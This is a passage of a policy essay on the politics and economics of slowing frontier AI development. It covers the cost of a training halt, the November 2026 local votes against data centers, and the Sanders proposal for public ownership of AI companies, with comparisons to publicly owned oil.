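The table also leaves out the stock market, where a halt might do more damage. Investors pay today for profits they expect from future models, so share prices could fall even if no company cancelled a data center. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share value they lose. If American shares are worth $70 trillion, 40% of that depends on AI, and a halt cut the AI part by a fifth, owners would lose $5.6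 trillion and spend about $170 billion less a year. That is roughly 0.5% of the economy, as much as in the worst row of the table.

The worst case in the table and the fall in share prices would together cost about 1% of the economy, as much as a mild recession. If companies cancelled 30% of their spending and share prices barely moved, the loss would be about 0.3%. Much of the economic risk depends on how investors react, which officials can't know in advance. They could reduce this risk by setting an end date for the slowdown, since a one-year delay to profits expected over decades should not lower share prices by a fifth.

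### Reasons to expect less pressure

Companies that would lose from a law have a reason to exaggerate the damage. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations. The predictions were too high for 14 and too low for only three. But the rules often cost less than predicted because they achieved less than regulators had planned, so their benefits were probably smaller too. With AI, officials depend even more on the companies' word, since the companies hold the figures on training. OpenAI's claim that its September pause hurt it competitively is weak evidence of how damaging a general halt would be, because its American rivals would have stopped too.

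Business also loses more often than Lindblom's argument suggests. Smith found in *American Business and Political Power*, a study of American lawmaking since the Second World War, that when companies unite, they lose in Congress unless the public supports them. The issues that unite them, such as tax rates and air pollution, also attract the most news coverage, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. Smith argues that companies gain the most when they work with think tanks to change what the public believes.

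Smith and Lindblom can both be right, because Smith studied fights that reached Congress and Lindblom was most concerned with proposals that never get there. The AI industry is divided, as its rival campaign networks showed in the midterms. This division could help supporters of a slowdown, who can quote chief executives on their side, but by Smith's reasoning it could also keep the issue technical and out of the news.

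A crash in AI shares might end the dependence. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value in one day at the end of October 2026, after they reported their results, according to Business Standard. By the three-cent estimate, that would reduce spending by less than $30 billion a year. A lasting fall would matter more, because the companies increasingly need outside money. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If investors stopped lending, the companies' spending would drop and officials would have less to protect.

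Officials might then become more eager to please the industry, since Swank found that governments cut corporate taxes more when investment was low and the economy was in crisis. Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the banks during the financial crash in October 2008, but it passed much stricter rules for them in July 2010.

### Whether the pressure overrides the public

This pressure works only because voters care about jobs and income. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government's approach to AI to help the economy grow, as well as to keep AI under human control. An official who drops a limit on training because it might cause a recession is therefore acting on a real public preference. But people can act on a real preference and still be coerced, as when a man hands his wallet to a robber. The comparison fits a company that threatens to leave in order to stop a law it could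 easily afford to follow, but not one that cancels a data center because the project would lose money.

AI investment also probably doesn't give voters the growth they want. Days before the midterms, the government reported strong growth, but consumer sentiment had fallen sharply and Trump's approval was at a record low, according to Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*. Gasoline cost more than $4 a gallon. Trump told reporters on the day of the report that "the country is doing unbelievably well", and five days later his party lost both houses of Congress. Voters evidently didn't reward him for growth that had done little for their pay.

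Voters might still punish a government that caused a loss they could see, and they could easily blame it if share prices fell on the day a halt became law. Officials have reason to fear this if they are considering a broad or indefinite ban. For a one-year halt that applied only to training and left existing products on sale, the direct loss looks small enough that many voters might accept it, and an official who rejected the halt on their behalf would be guessing at their views. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of major bills before Congress votes on them, could give officials and voters a better estimate of the loss than the companies' own.

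## What happened when local voters decided on data centers

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms, voters in dozens of American towns decided whether companies could build data centers near them, and almost everywhere they chose limits. No electorate has voted on the pace of AI itself, so these ballots are the closest thing to a direct public vote on AI expansion. But a town can decide only what happens on its own land, and people can oppose a data center without opposing AI.

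### The measures and the margins

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a tally by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, cited in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Ohio had 21 of the measures, Illinois had seven, and the rest were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that 77% of voters overall sided against data centers and that citizens, rather than officials, initiated more than half of the measures.

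Some outlets gave the total as 45 or 47. The larger number seems to include votes from earlier in the year. Ballotpedia (2026) listed six measures decided before November, which with the 41 makes 47. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reported that voters had decided 47 of at least 50 measures on 2026 ballots by 4 November. The count of 45 covers November alone and comes from other trackers, including Redbud Consulting. These trackers probably found more measures in Maine. Trapnell's (2026) counts for other states, in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, leave at most six of the 41 for Maine, fewer than Illinois had. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, which used a higher total, ranked Maine second after Ohio. In all the final counts, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

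Many of Ohio's data center ballot measures set a threshold of 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 homes use on average. The table uses the unofficial results in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*.

| Type of measure in Ohio | Number | Share of voters choosing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers, or on those above a set size | 11 | 61% to 82% |
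| Reversal of a decision to rezone farmland for industry | 4 | at least 79% |
| Zoning review for large developments | 2 | 53% and 60% |
| Citywide vote on each large development | 1 | 55% |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks, plus noise limits | 1 | 87% |
| Vote on one developer's agreement with a village | 1 | 82% |
| Advisory question on allowing data centers | 1 | 87% |

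The zoning reviews and the citywide vote, which would apply to large projects of any kind, got the least support. Harwood's measure, the only proposed limit that voters rejected, also covered industry in general. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, by contrast, likely voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban by about three to one. A general review might delay a factory that residents want, while a ban on data centers restricts no other business. Different towns voted on different measures, though, so this is only a rough comparison.

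Outside Ohio, one Kansas community banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million on a former car factory site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus.

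The margins probably exaggerate how widespread the opposition is, because people organise petitions mainly where a developer has already appeared. Ohio's 11 bans won an average of 73% of the vote, while an October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of the state's adults opposed data centers in their communities (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Part of that gap may exist because the poll let people say they were unsure and the ballot did not. A national Gallup poll in May was closer to the ballot results, with about 70% of Americans opposing data centers in their area (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026).

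### Harwood and four Ohio towns

Harwood has about 940 residents and a $3 billion data center under construction at its edge. Applied Digital, the developer, won the city council's approval in September 2025 and started building about three weeks after residents first heard of the project. Michael Swartz, a resident and software developer, then proposed an amendment to the town's charter that would require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Voters rejected it 325 to 105. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* reports that the amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital project, so the result does not show that three-quarters of voters wanted the data center.

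The town's leaders campaigned against the amendment. A councilman warned that Applied Digital might withdraw its site from the town's boundaries and that the town would then lose the tax revenue, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Swartz said the town's ballot wording made his proposal sound so unattractive that even he would have voted no.

Harwood also had more to gain than most towns. The data center should bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times what the town collected in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. That is about $1,750 per resident. One man voted no after the local electricity cooperative assured him the data center would not raise his bills. He said he did not like data centers or AI but thought the project was good for the town.

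In Piqua, Ohio, the city commission approved a $1 billion Meta data center in late 2025 through an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings. Residents petitioned to recall three of the five commissioners. At least 70% of voters supported each recall, and 67% approved a ban on data centers larger than 25 megawatts. According to WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026), turnout was 36%, and the mayor, one of the three recalled, had called the project Piqua's best economic development in 40 years. The new commission chose Paul Simmons, who had voted against the project, as mayor. The city said it did not know whether the ban applied to Meta's data center. Piqua will vote on another amendment to the same part of its charter in February 2027.

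Trenton's city council tried to keep a similar ban off the ballot. It said the petition needed signatures from 10% of registered voters, or 820 people, and the organisers had 336. The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled that they needed only 10% of those who voted in the last city election, or 128, according to *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (Court News Ohio, 2026). Voters then passed the ban with 80% of the vote. Nine days later the developer Prologis sued the city. Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton, ten times the new limit, and argues that it has vested rights, a legal protection for projects that already have permits and heavy investment. Construction has continued during the lawsuit, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026).

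Sunbury's ban came at an earlier stage of a project. Amazon planned a $2 billion data center there but did not expect to start building until 2028. Voters approved a 25-megawatt limit, with 79% in favor. In mid-November, city officials were still working out what the vote meant for Amazon, according to The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026).

Upper Sandusky's organisers qualified for the ballot with only 17 signatures to spare, and their ban won 77% of the vote. Smartland Energy had wanted to build a gas power plant there and sell the electricity to a future data center next door, but it withdrew its zoning request before the vote, after residents filled public meetings. The site had no data center operator yet when the vote blocked it.

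Local votes did not always bind the officials who had to apply them. In Sprigg Township, 53% of voters approved a zoning review process, hoping to stop an Amazon data center. When residents asked for a one-year moratorium, the township's trustees took no action and left by the back door, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026). Amazon's lawyers said the company would apply to continue under the new rules. The New Republic listed further votes in Arkansas on 1 December and in North Dakota on 15 December.

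### What people thought they were voting on

The people reporters interviewed talked mostly about electricity bills, and then about water, noise, farmland and officials who had kept plans secret. Few said they were voting against AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door he knocked on. A Piqua voter said the city's project "felt like it was done sneakily", according to WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). Angela Huffman, who helped organise the Upper Sandusky campaign, said she did not oppose AI in general.

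In November, the trustees of Pierce Township, near Cincinnati, began the process of banning data centers and, at the same meeting, nuclear power plants. Worry about superintelligence cannot explain the nuclear ban, which is easier to understand as a wish to protect a stretch of the Ohio River where an old power station has already left toxic coal ash. The clearest remark about fear of AI came from a resident who opposed the data center ban. He said he understood the fear, but that AI would exist "whether you like it or not", according to WVXU's *Data centers, nuclear power on their way to being banned* (2026).

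The campaigns may have obscured some voters' fear of AI. A town can regulate noise and land use but not training runs, so organisers and their lawyers had good reason to talk about noise and land. Someone who feared losing their job to AI had no other measure to vote on. The results cannot distinguish these voters from neighbors worried about bills. Pollsters have rarely asked opponents of a nearby data center whether they would accept the same building somewhere else. If most said yes, that would mean the votes were about location.

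### Why local votes favor caution

The benefits of a data center are spread across everybody who uses AI, while much of the harm falls on the people next door. Suppose a data center gives Americans benefits worth $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each of 340 million people. If it also costs each of 10,000 nearby residents $200 a year in noise and higher bills, they lose $2 million in total, and the country gains 500 times as much. Each resident still has a financial reason to vote no, because the data center would leave them $197 a year worse off. If the developer builds elsewhere, they keep the $3, since people can use ChatGPT wherever its computers are.

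A national slowdown would not let voters avoid its drawbacks like this, because if it delayed a cancer treatment, it would do so in every town. The large majorities against data centers therefore do not show that voters would give up AI's benefits, and they are poor evidence for the second premise, that the public still wants a slowdown when it has drawbacks. They are also poor evidence about fear of catastrophe, because keeping a data center out of one town does almost nothing to reduce that risk.

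Towns do accept some unpleasant industries when residents expect enough of the money. Fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking up underground rock, can pay landowners directly and create work nearby. In November 2014, three of four Ohio communities rejected measures against it. Youngstown, a former steel city, did so for the fourth time, with only 42% voting for the measure, according to Paulman's *Three out of four Ohio towns reject anti-fracking measures*.

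Data centers create few permanent jobs for their size. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce says the industry contributed $9.1 billion to the state's economy in 2025 and supported 69,600 jobs, according to WOWO, but that job count includes construction jobs, which end when the building is finished. Meta promised Piqua more than 1,000 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $10 million it invests, compared with one for every $15 million in Harwood. Meta also pledged $8 million for Piqua's emergency services, a one-time payment of about $400 for each of the city's roughly 20,000 residents. Harwood can expect over four times as much per resident every year, which may help explain why the two places voted differently.

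### How much computing power the votes block

Most projects that already had permits are going ahead. WVXU expected permitted projects to proceed across Ohio, where companies have more than 200 data centers planned or under construction. Even officials who want a pause often exempt the projects they know about. A proposed yearlong moratorium in Pulaski County, Arkansas, which failed by two votes in June, would have exempted a planned data center whose power demand could reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026).

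Two estimates of how much data center capacity local opposition has held back differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts companies expected to open by 2027. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reported that Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025. At around $10 billion per gigawatt, the approximate cost of the Harwood and Janesville projects, that is nearly 10 gigawatts, or a quarter of the 38.

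The second estimate probably overstates lost capacity, because it counts projects that opponents only delayed, some for just a few months, and some that would not have opened by 2027. The first may be too low because it leaves out developers who gave up before a town passed a ban, as Smartland Energy did in Upper Sandusky.

The November votes add little to either figure. If they stopped the projects in Trenton, Sunbury, Piqua, Janesville and Upper Sandusky, developers would lose about 1.5 gigawatts, or 4% of the 38 gigawatts. This total uses the same cost per gigawatt to estimate sizes that haven't been published. It leaves out some projects of unknown size, but includes Trenton's data center, which Prologis is still building, and Sunbury's, which would have opened too late to count.

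Suppose the country's AI computing power doubles in a year, so half of the year-end total is new. If local opposition blocks 6% of the new half, the total is 3% smaller than planned, and growth at that speed makes up the difference in about two weeks. If opposition blocks a quarter, the shortfall is 12.5% and takes about ten weeks to make up. The frontier would probably be delayed by less than that, because a company short of chips can protect its largest training runs by serving fewer customers.

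Even these delays would be shorter if developers built replacements elsewhere, which they can do in other towns, states or countries. A developer looking for 400 to 500 megawatts near Cassville, Wisconsin, was also considering Indiana and North Dakota when the town adopted restrictions. The town's attorney said the company was looking for "the lowest-hanging fruit with the least amount of regulations", according to Civic Media (2026). Applied Digital originally wanted to build in Fargo but objected to the city's fees and chose Harwood, ten miles away. Officials in Union, near Dayton, unanimously approved the height of a new data center building at a ten-minute meeting with no public comment, according to WHIO-TV's *Union residents protest as city approves 90-foot data center near airport* (2026).

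As more places refuse data centers, developers have a harder time moving rejected projects elsewhere. After Trenton's vote, neighboring St. Clair Township moved to ban data centers from land that Amazon had once hoped Trenton would annex for an 18-building campus, according to WCPO's *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers*. Ohio already had more than 125 local moratoriums before the election. Each new refusal also makes the remaining sites more valuable. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advised investors that existing data centers may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. Frontier developers can usually afford higher rents better than universities and start-ups can, so a shortage might slow universities and start-ups before it slows the frontier.

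### Pauses for whole states and for the country

A statewide pause would prevent developers from moving to the next town. Maine came closest to enacting one with LD 307, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed. The bill would have halted data center construction until November 2027, according to MultiState. Maine has few large data centers, so it would have given up little, as Switzerland did with its 2005 moratorium on genetically modified crops. Several Maine towns passed their own 180-day moratoriums in November.

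Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) reported that the group had about three months to collect over 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties. It missed the deadline and now aims for the 2027 ballot. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban. Ohio's legislators could still overrule local bans before the 2027 election, as Texas legislators did with fracking. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014, and six months later the state passed a law that stopped cities from doing so.

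Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, proposes a conditional moratorium. Developers could build only if they paid all of their utility costs, provided well-paid union jobs and chose sites where an employer had closed. The largest companies can afford the first two conditions. The limit on sites is more likely to cause delay, because few old factory sites are large enough and close enough to a high-capacity power line.

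In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium until the state writes more thorough rules. A moratorium there could affect the frontier more than all the Ohio votes together, since OpenAI has one of its largest data center campuses in Abilene. But a pause on new projects would leave that campus running, and it would slow only training runs that needed data centers not yet under construction.

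The national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would prevent companies from moving blocked data centers to other states, because they could start no new ones anywhere in the country. The effect would build up over several years, as projects already under construction opened and no others followed. Meanwhile, research would keep improving what developers could do with their existing chips. For the pause to matter, Congress would have to keep it in place through at least one presidential election.

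### The objection from the left

Some opponents of the AI companies think moratoriums are a mistake. An essay in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, calls a data center moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". It argues that a pause meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably make it worse, and that people need democratic oversight of how AI develops. The advice to investors in National Law Review supports part of this argument, since companies that already own data centers gain when their rivals cannot build. A moratorium also controls only whether and where companies can build data centers. It does not require safety tests or regulate who profits from the models.

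Supporters can reply that voters used the power they had. Trenton's residents could collect 336 signatures, even though they had no vote on safety tests. Black-led groups in Memphis had fought Elon Musk's xAI over pollution before most of these campaigns began, and Mother Jones describes their demand as a meaningful say in whether such facilities get built at all. A local vote is a form of democratic oversight for people who have never had that say.

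Local votes also give towns bargaining power. Thor Equities, a developer that sued Urbana, Ohio, over its restrictions, offered the city $50 million to settle and let it build, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). After the election, one industry group announced a voluntary pledge on transparency and local investment. But using votes to win payments would not slow AI development, because developers could afford them and would still build the data centers. Paying each of Janesville's roughly 66,000 residents $500 a year, for example, would cost $33 million a year, or 0.4% of the price of the campus.

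## Whether public ownership would make the public cautious or eager

Paying a town's residents to accept a data center gives them a reason to want it built. Public ownership of AI companies would have a similar effect on a whole country, because it would give citizens *income rights*, meaning a claim on the profits. It would also give their representatives *control rights*, meaning votes on what the companies do, which they could use to delay a training run.

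How strongly income rights would make the public favor speed depends on its share of the profit. In the invented electorate that chose slow AI by 60 votes to 40, fast AI earned the five shareholders a total of 750 and cost each of the 60 losers 5. If the public owned half the shares and divided the gains equally, each of the 100 voters would receive 3.75, so the 60 would still lose from fast AI and vote against it. If the public owned all the shares, each voter would receive 7.5 and everyone would vote for fast AI. Fast AI wins the vote once the public owns more than two-thirds of the shares.

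### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centers, the chips inside them or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares to a government investment fund until the fund held 50%.

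A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote these shares on Americans' behalf. The president would choose its members from lists submitted by Senate and House leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would also appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government equal representation on each company's board. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice it might have more power, since many shareholders never vote.

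Sanders presented the bill partly as a way to control the pace of AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, quotes him as saying, "The American people must have the ability to slow it down." But the bill has no clause on pace. It gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. One commissioner could cite public safety to delay a training run, and another could cite solvency to oppose the delay. The bill would, however, protect directors from shareholder lawsuits for putting these goals ahead of profit.

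The choice of commissioners would therefore matter a great deal. One seat is for someone with experience developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former AI company executive could fill it after two years away from the industry. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the same seat as one for expertise in AI safety. Another seat is for a representative of public safety or national security, and someone with a national security background might worry more about China than about accidents. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, though the Supreme Court has weakened this kind of protection in several cases since 2020.

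Another clause would make a general slowdown harder by barring the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could press OpenAI to wait three months before a training run, but if it pressed Anthropic and xAI to do the same, their private shareholders could argue that it was coordinating rivals. The commission might then have to slow one company at a time, and that company would lose ground to the others.

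The bill could slow American developers anyway by making it more expensive to raise money. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth 100, so its private owners hold 50. It sells new shares for 10 to pay for a training run that adds 10 to its value. Private owners now hold 55 of the company's 110, but the new investors need shares worth the 10 they paid, which leaves the old owners with 45. The old owners would break even only if the run added 20.

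A company could avoid this penalty by borrowing or by spending its own profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money in June, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Google could no longer fund its models from search advertising, because the bill would make it split off its AI business within 90 days. The tax on payouts described earlier left owners a good reason to invest, whereas this penalty falls directly on new investment.

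The bill has little chance of becoming law. It went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no further action by August. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) pointed out that companies or their shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional.

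### What a year's pause would cost a household

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices. Each year the government could withdraw 5% of that, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per American. Congress would decide how to divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing.

Suppose Congress paid all of it to households, starting with $4,000 a year for a family of four, and the fund grew by 10% a year after each payment. Suppose also that a one-year pause in frontier training stopped that growth for a year, after which it resumed at the same rate.

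| Payment to a family of four | Without a pause | With a one-year pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Second | $4,400 | $4,000 | $400 |
| Third | $4,840 | $4,400 | $440 |
| Tenth | $9,432 | $8,574 | $857 |
| Total of ten payments | $63,750 | $58,318 | $5,432 |

The pause would cost each member of the family about $1,360 over ten payments. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, which puts the life of a person with 40 years left at $10 million. A selfish person should accept the pause if it cut their chance of dying by more than about one in 7,400. Someone who thinks advanced AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would cut that risk by a fiftieth, should vote for the pause. The dividend is too small to justify haste for anyone who takes the risk seriously, unless a pause would also delay medical treatments.

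Voters may not reason this way, and how visible the loss is could matter as much as its size. In the example, the second payment is the same as the first, so many families might not notice the loss. If share prices fell by a fifth when the pause began, the payment would drop from $4,000 to $3,200, and families would notice. A lasting fall of that size would cost the family $12,750 over ten payments.

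Families would also have more to lose from a delay if AI replaced their wages. If the payments reached $20,000 a person and the fund was still growing by 10% a year, a year's delay would cost each person $2,000 in the first year alone, and some people might have no other income.

In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders said the public would not lose any money even if the AI bubble burst. This is true in that the government would pay nothing for the shares. But payments from the fund would shrink if its value fell, and a family that had taken on a larger mortgage because of them would feel the loss.

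The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments. If the $350 billion came entirely from company dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would receive the other half. That is almost as much as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, and cash paid out as dividends would not be available to buy chips.

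A public that wants income quickly could therefore slow the frontier without meaning to. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, pumped about 3.4 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2004 and roughly half that by 2020. Its largest field was being depleted, but the government had also taken so much of its revenue that Pemex had little left to develop new fields.

### The argument over nationalization

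Supporters of nationalization mostly argue about fairness. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that the public built AI through its collective work and should own it. If taxpayers have to rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, he wants them to receive ownership in return. Ben Burgis, in Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), thinks there is a good case for going beyond Sanders's 50%. He argues that executives who predict AI will destroy a large share of jobs can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Someone who accepts these arguments for sharing AI's profits could still want AI to advance quickly.

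The economist Cecilia Rikap objects that ownership does not equal control, according to Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*. She also calls American nationalization a "nationalist trap", because people in other countries supplied some of the data that trained the models. She wants international democratic control and new public institutions. The article proposes giving decision-making power to the people AI affects most, including workers whose jobs it threatens. These workers would be more likely to favor delay than a Treasury that depended on AI revenue, though nobody has tested this.

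Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, makes a philosophical version of Rikap's point in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024). He notes that a large company's shareholders own it together, but its managers usually control it. Likewise, a small political elite could abuse public ownership if citizens did not control the state. He concludes that concerns about justice and democracy don't necessarily require abandoning private ownership, but he thinks the case for collective ownership is strongest if private AI companies could become powerful enough to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy. That threat could be a good reason for public ownership even if public ownership had no effect on the pace of AI development.

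The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes any government stake, even a small one. It predicts that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, that companies would compete for political favor, and that the government could pressure developers over what their models tell people. It also expects progress to stagnate. R Street and Sanders both expect ownership to restrain the companies, but they disagree about whether that would be good.

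The government might instead protect the AI companies, according to one of R Street's own arguments. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the American airline regulator in the late 1970s, observed that an agency responsible for an industry's performance tends to confuse the public's interest with that of existing companies. A commission whose fund paid every household would be under even more pressure to keep the companies healthy.

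Security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders make a similar objection in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They argue that the plan would tie the public interest to the companies' share prices and give the government a reason to remove regulations. But they see more promise in full control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they suggest that nationalized laboratories could limit the resources they spend on training based on the costs and benefits to the public. The two positions are consistent if a government that runs a laboratory cares less about its share price than one that holds half the stock.

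President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes that would give the government a direct cut of AI companies' gains. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman privately pitched a government stake to administration officials well before Senator Sanders announced his plan. Altman probably did not expect a stake to lead the government to slow OpenAI down.

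### Norway's moderate pace

Norway was cautious at first about extracting its publicly owned oil, but later largely abandoned that caution. It began producing oil from the North Sea in 1971 and created a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972. In 1974 the government proposed extracting oil at a "moderate pace", and parliament agreed. Politicians feared that a flood of oil money would push up prices and draw workers away from farming, fishing and manufacturing, and they wanted to leave some oil for later generations. They set a ceiling of 90 million tonnes of oil and gas a year (about 1.8 million barrels a day), counting gas by its energy content.

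The ceiling did not restrict output at first, because Norway produced less than two million tonnes in 1974. Output passed the ceiling around 1989 and kept rising until 2004, when it peaked at about two and a half times the limit parliament had set.

A government committee had recommended in 1983 that Norway stop relying on a production ceiling, partly because a field's output is hard to control once companies have built the platforms. When the price of oil collapsed in 1986, the state budget and many jobs on the west coast already depended on oil, and expanding production was one way to replace the lost income. In 1990 parliament created a fund to invest oil money abroad, which removed much of the original reason for caution. Norway could spend the income gradually even if it extracted the oil quickly, so the economy was less likely to overheat.

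Public ownership may still have slowed Norway's oil production for a while. Britain began producing oil in the North Sea in 1975, four years after Norway, and relied much more on private companies. By 1985 it was pumping more than three times as much oil as Norway. Geology and Britain's urgent need for money in the 1970s each explain part of the gap. The comparison is still consistent with a decade or so of extra caution in Norway, which would be a very long delay for AI.

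The Norwegian state also learned that owning a company did not mean controlling it. By the early 1980s Statoil was so rich that many politicians feared it, and from 1985 parliament sent much of its income directly to the state. In 1987 Statoil's refinery at Mongstad ran billions of kroner over budget, and the company's board and chief executive were forced out. This supports Rikap's argument, since the government owned every share and still could not keep one building project on budget.

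Norway has used its control of oil to limit production several times, including in 1998, 2002 and 2020, but its aim was to support the price. It has also kept the waters around the Lofoten islands closed to drilling for decades to protect their fisheries and scenery. Lofoten is the better precedent for slower AI, because the state gave up income to avoid a risk. But it gave up only a small part of its oil and kept producing everywhere else.

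### Oil money in Alaska and Ecuador

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. If such payments make people eager, Alaskans should want more drilling because of them. Alaskans do support drilling, and for years large majorities told pollsters they wanted it in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. But most already wanted the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the early 1970s, about a decade before the first dividend in 1982. Oil also provides jobs and pays for much of the state government, which has not taxed personal income since 1980. Politicians in North Dakota and Wyoming, which pay no such dividend, are just as keen on drilling. No study seems to have separated the dividend's effect from other reasons for supporting drilling.

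The effect is probably small, because one new oil field would add little to each dividend. Suppose a new field on state land produces 100,000 barrels a day, which sell for $70 each. That brings in about $2.6 billion a year. The state might receive an eighth of that as a royalty, and a quarter of the royalty, or $80 million, goes into the fund. The state withdraws about 5% of the fund's value each year, so a year's production would add $4 million to the yearly withdrawal. Even if the legislature spent all of that on dividends, each of roughly 600,000 recipients would get less than $7 more a year. The fund invests in companies around the world, so the dividend depends far more on stock markets than on drilling.

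Alaskans have defended the payment itself. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, during a budget crisis, and became deeply unpopular. He abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and voters chose Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment. Senator Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so voters who defended their payments would also be defending the price of AI shares.

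Voters in Ecuador have chosen to give up income from a publicly owned resource. In August 2023, about 59% voted to stop drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, a section of the Amazon rainforest where the state company Petroecuador was pumping about an eighth of the country's oil. The government had warned that stopping would cost around $1.2 billion a year, or about $67 per person. That was roughly 1% of the average income of around $6,500, a larger share of income than Americans would lose in the first year of the pause described above, which would cost them $100 per person.

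The Yasuní vote is encouraging for supporters of caution, but it differs from the Sanders plan because Ecuadorians did not receive the oil money as a yearly payment. The vote also did not guarantee prompt action, since a year later the government had closed only a handful of more than 200 wells and said it needed about five more years.

### Publicly owned polluters

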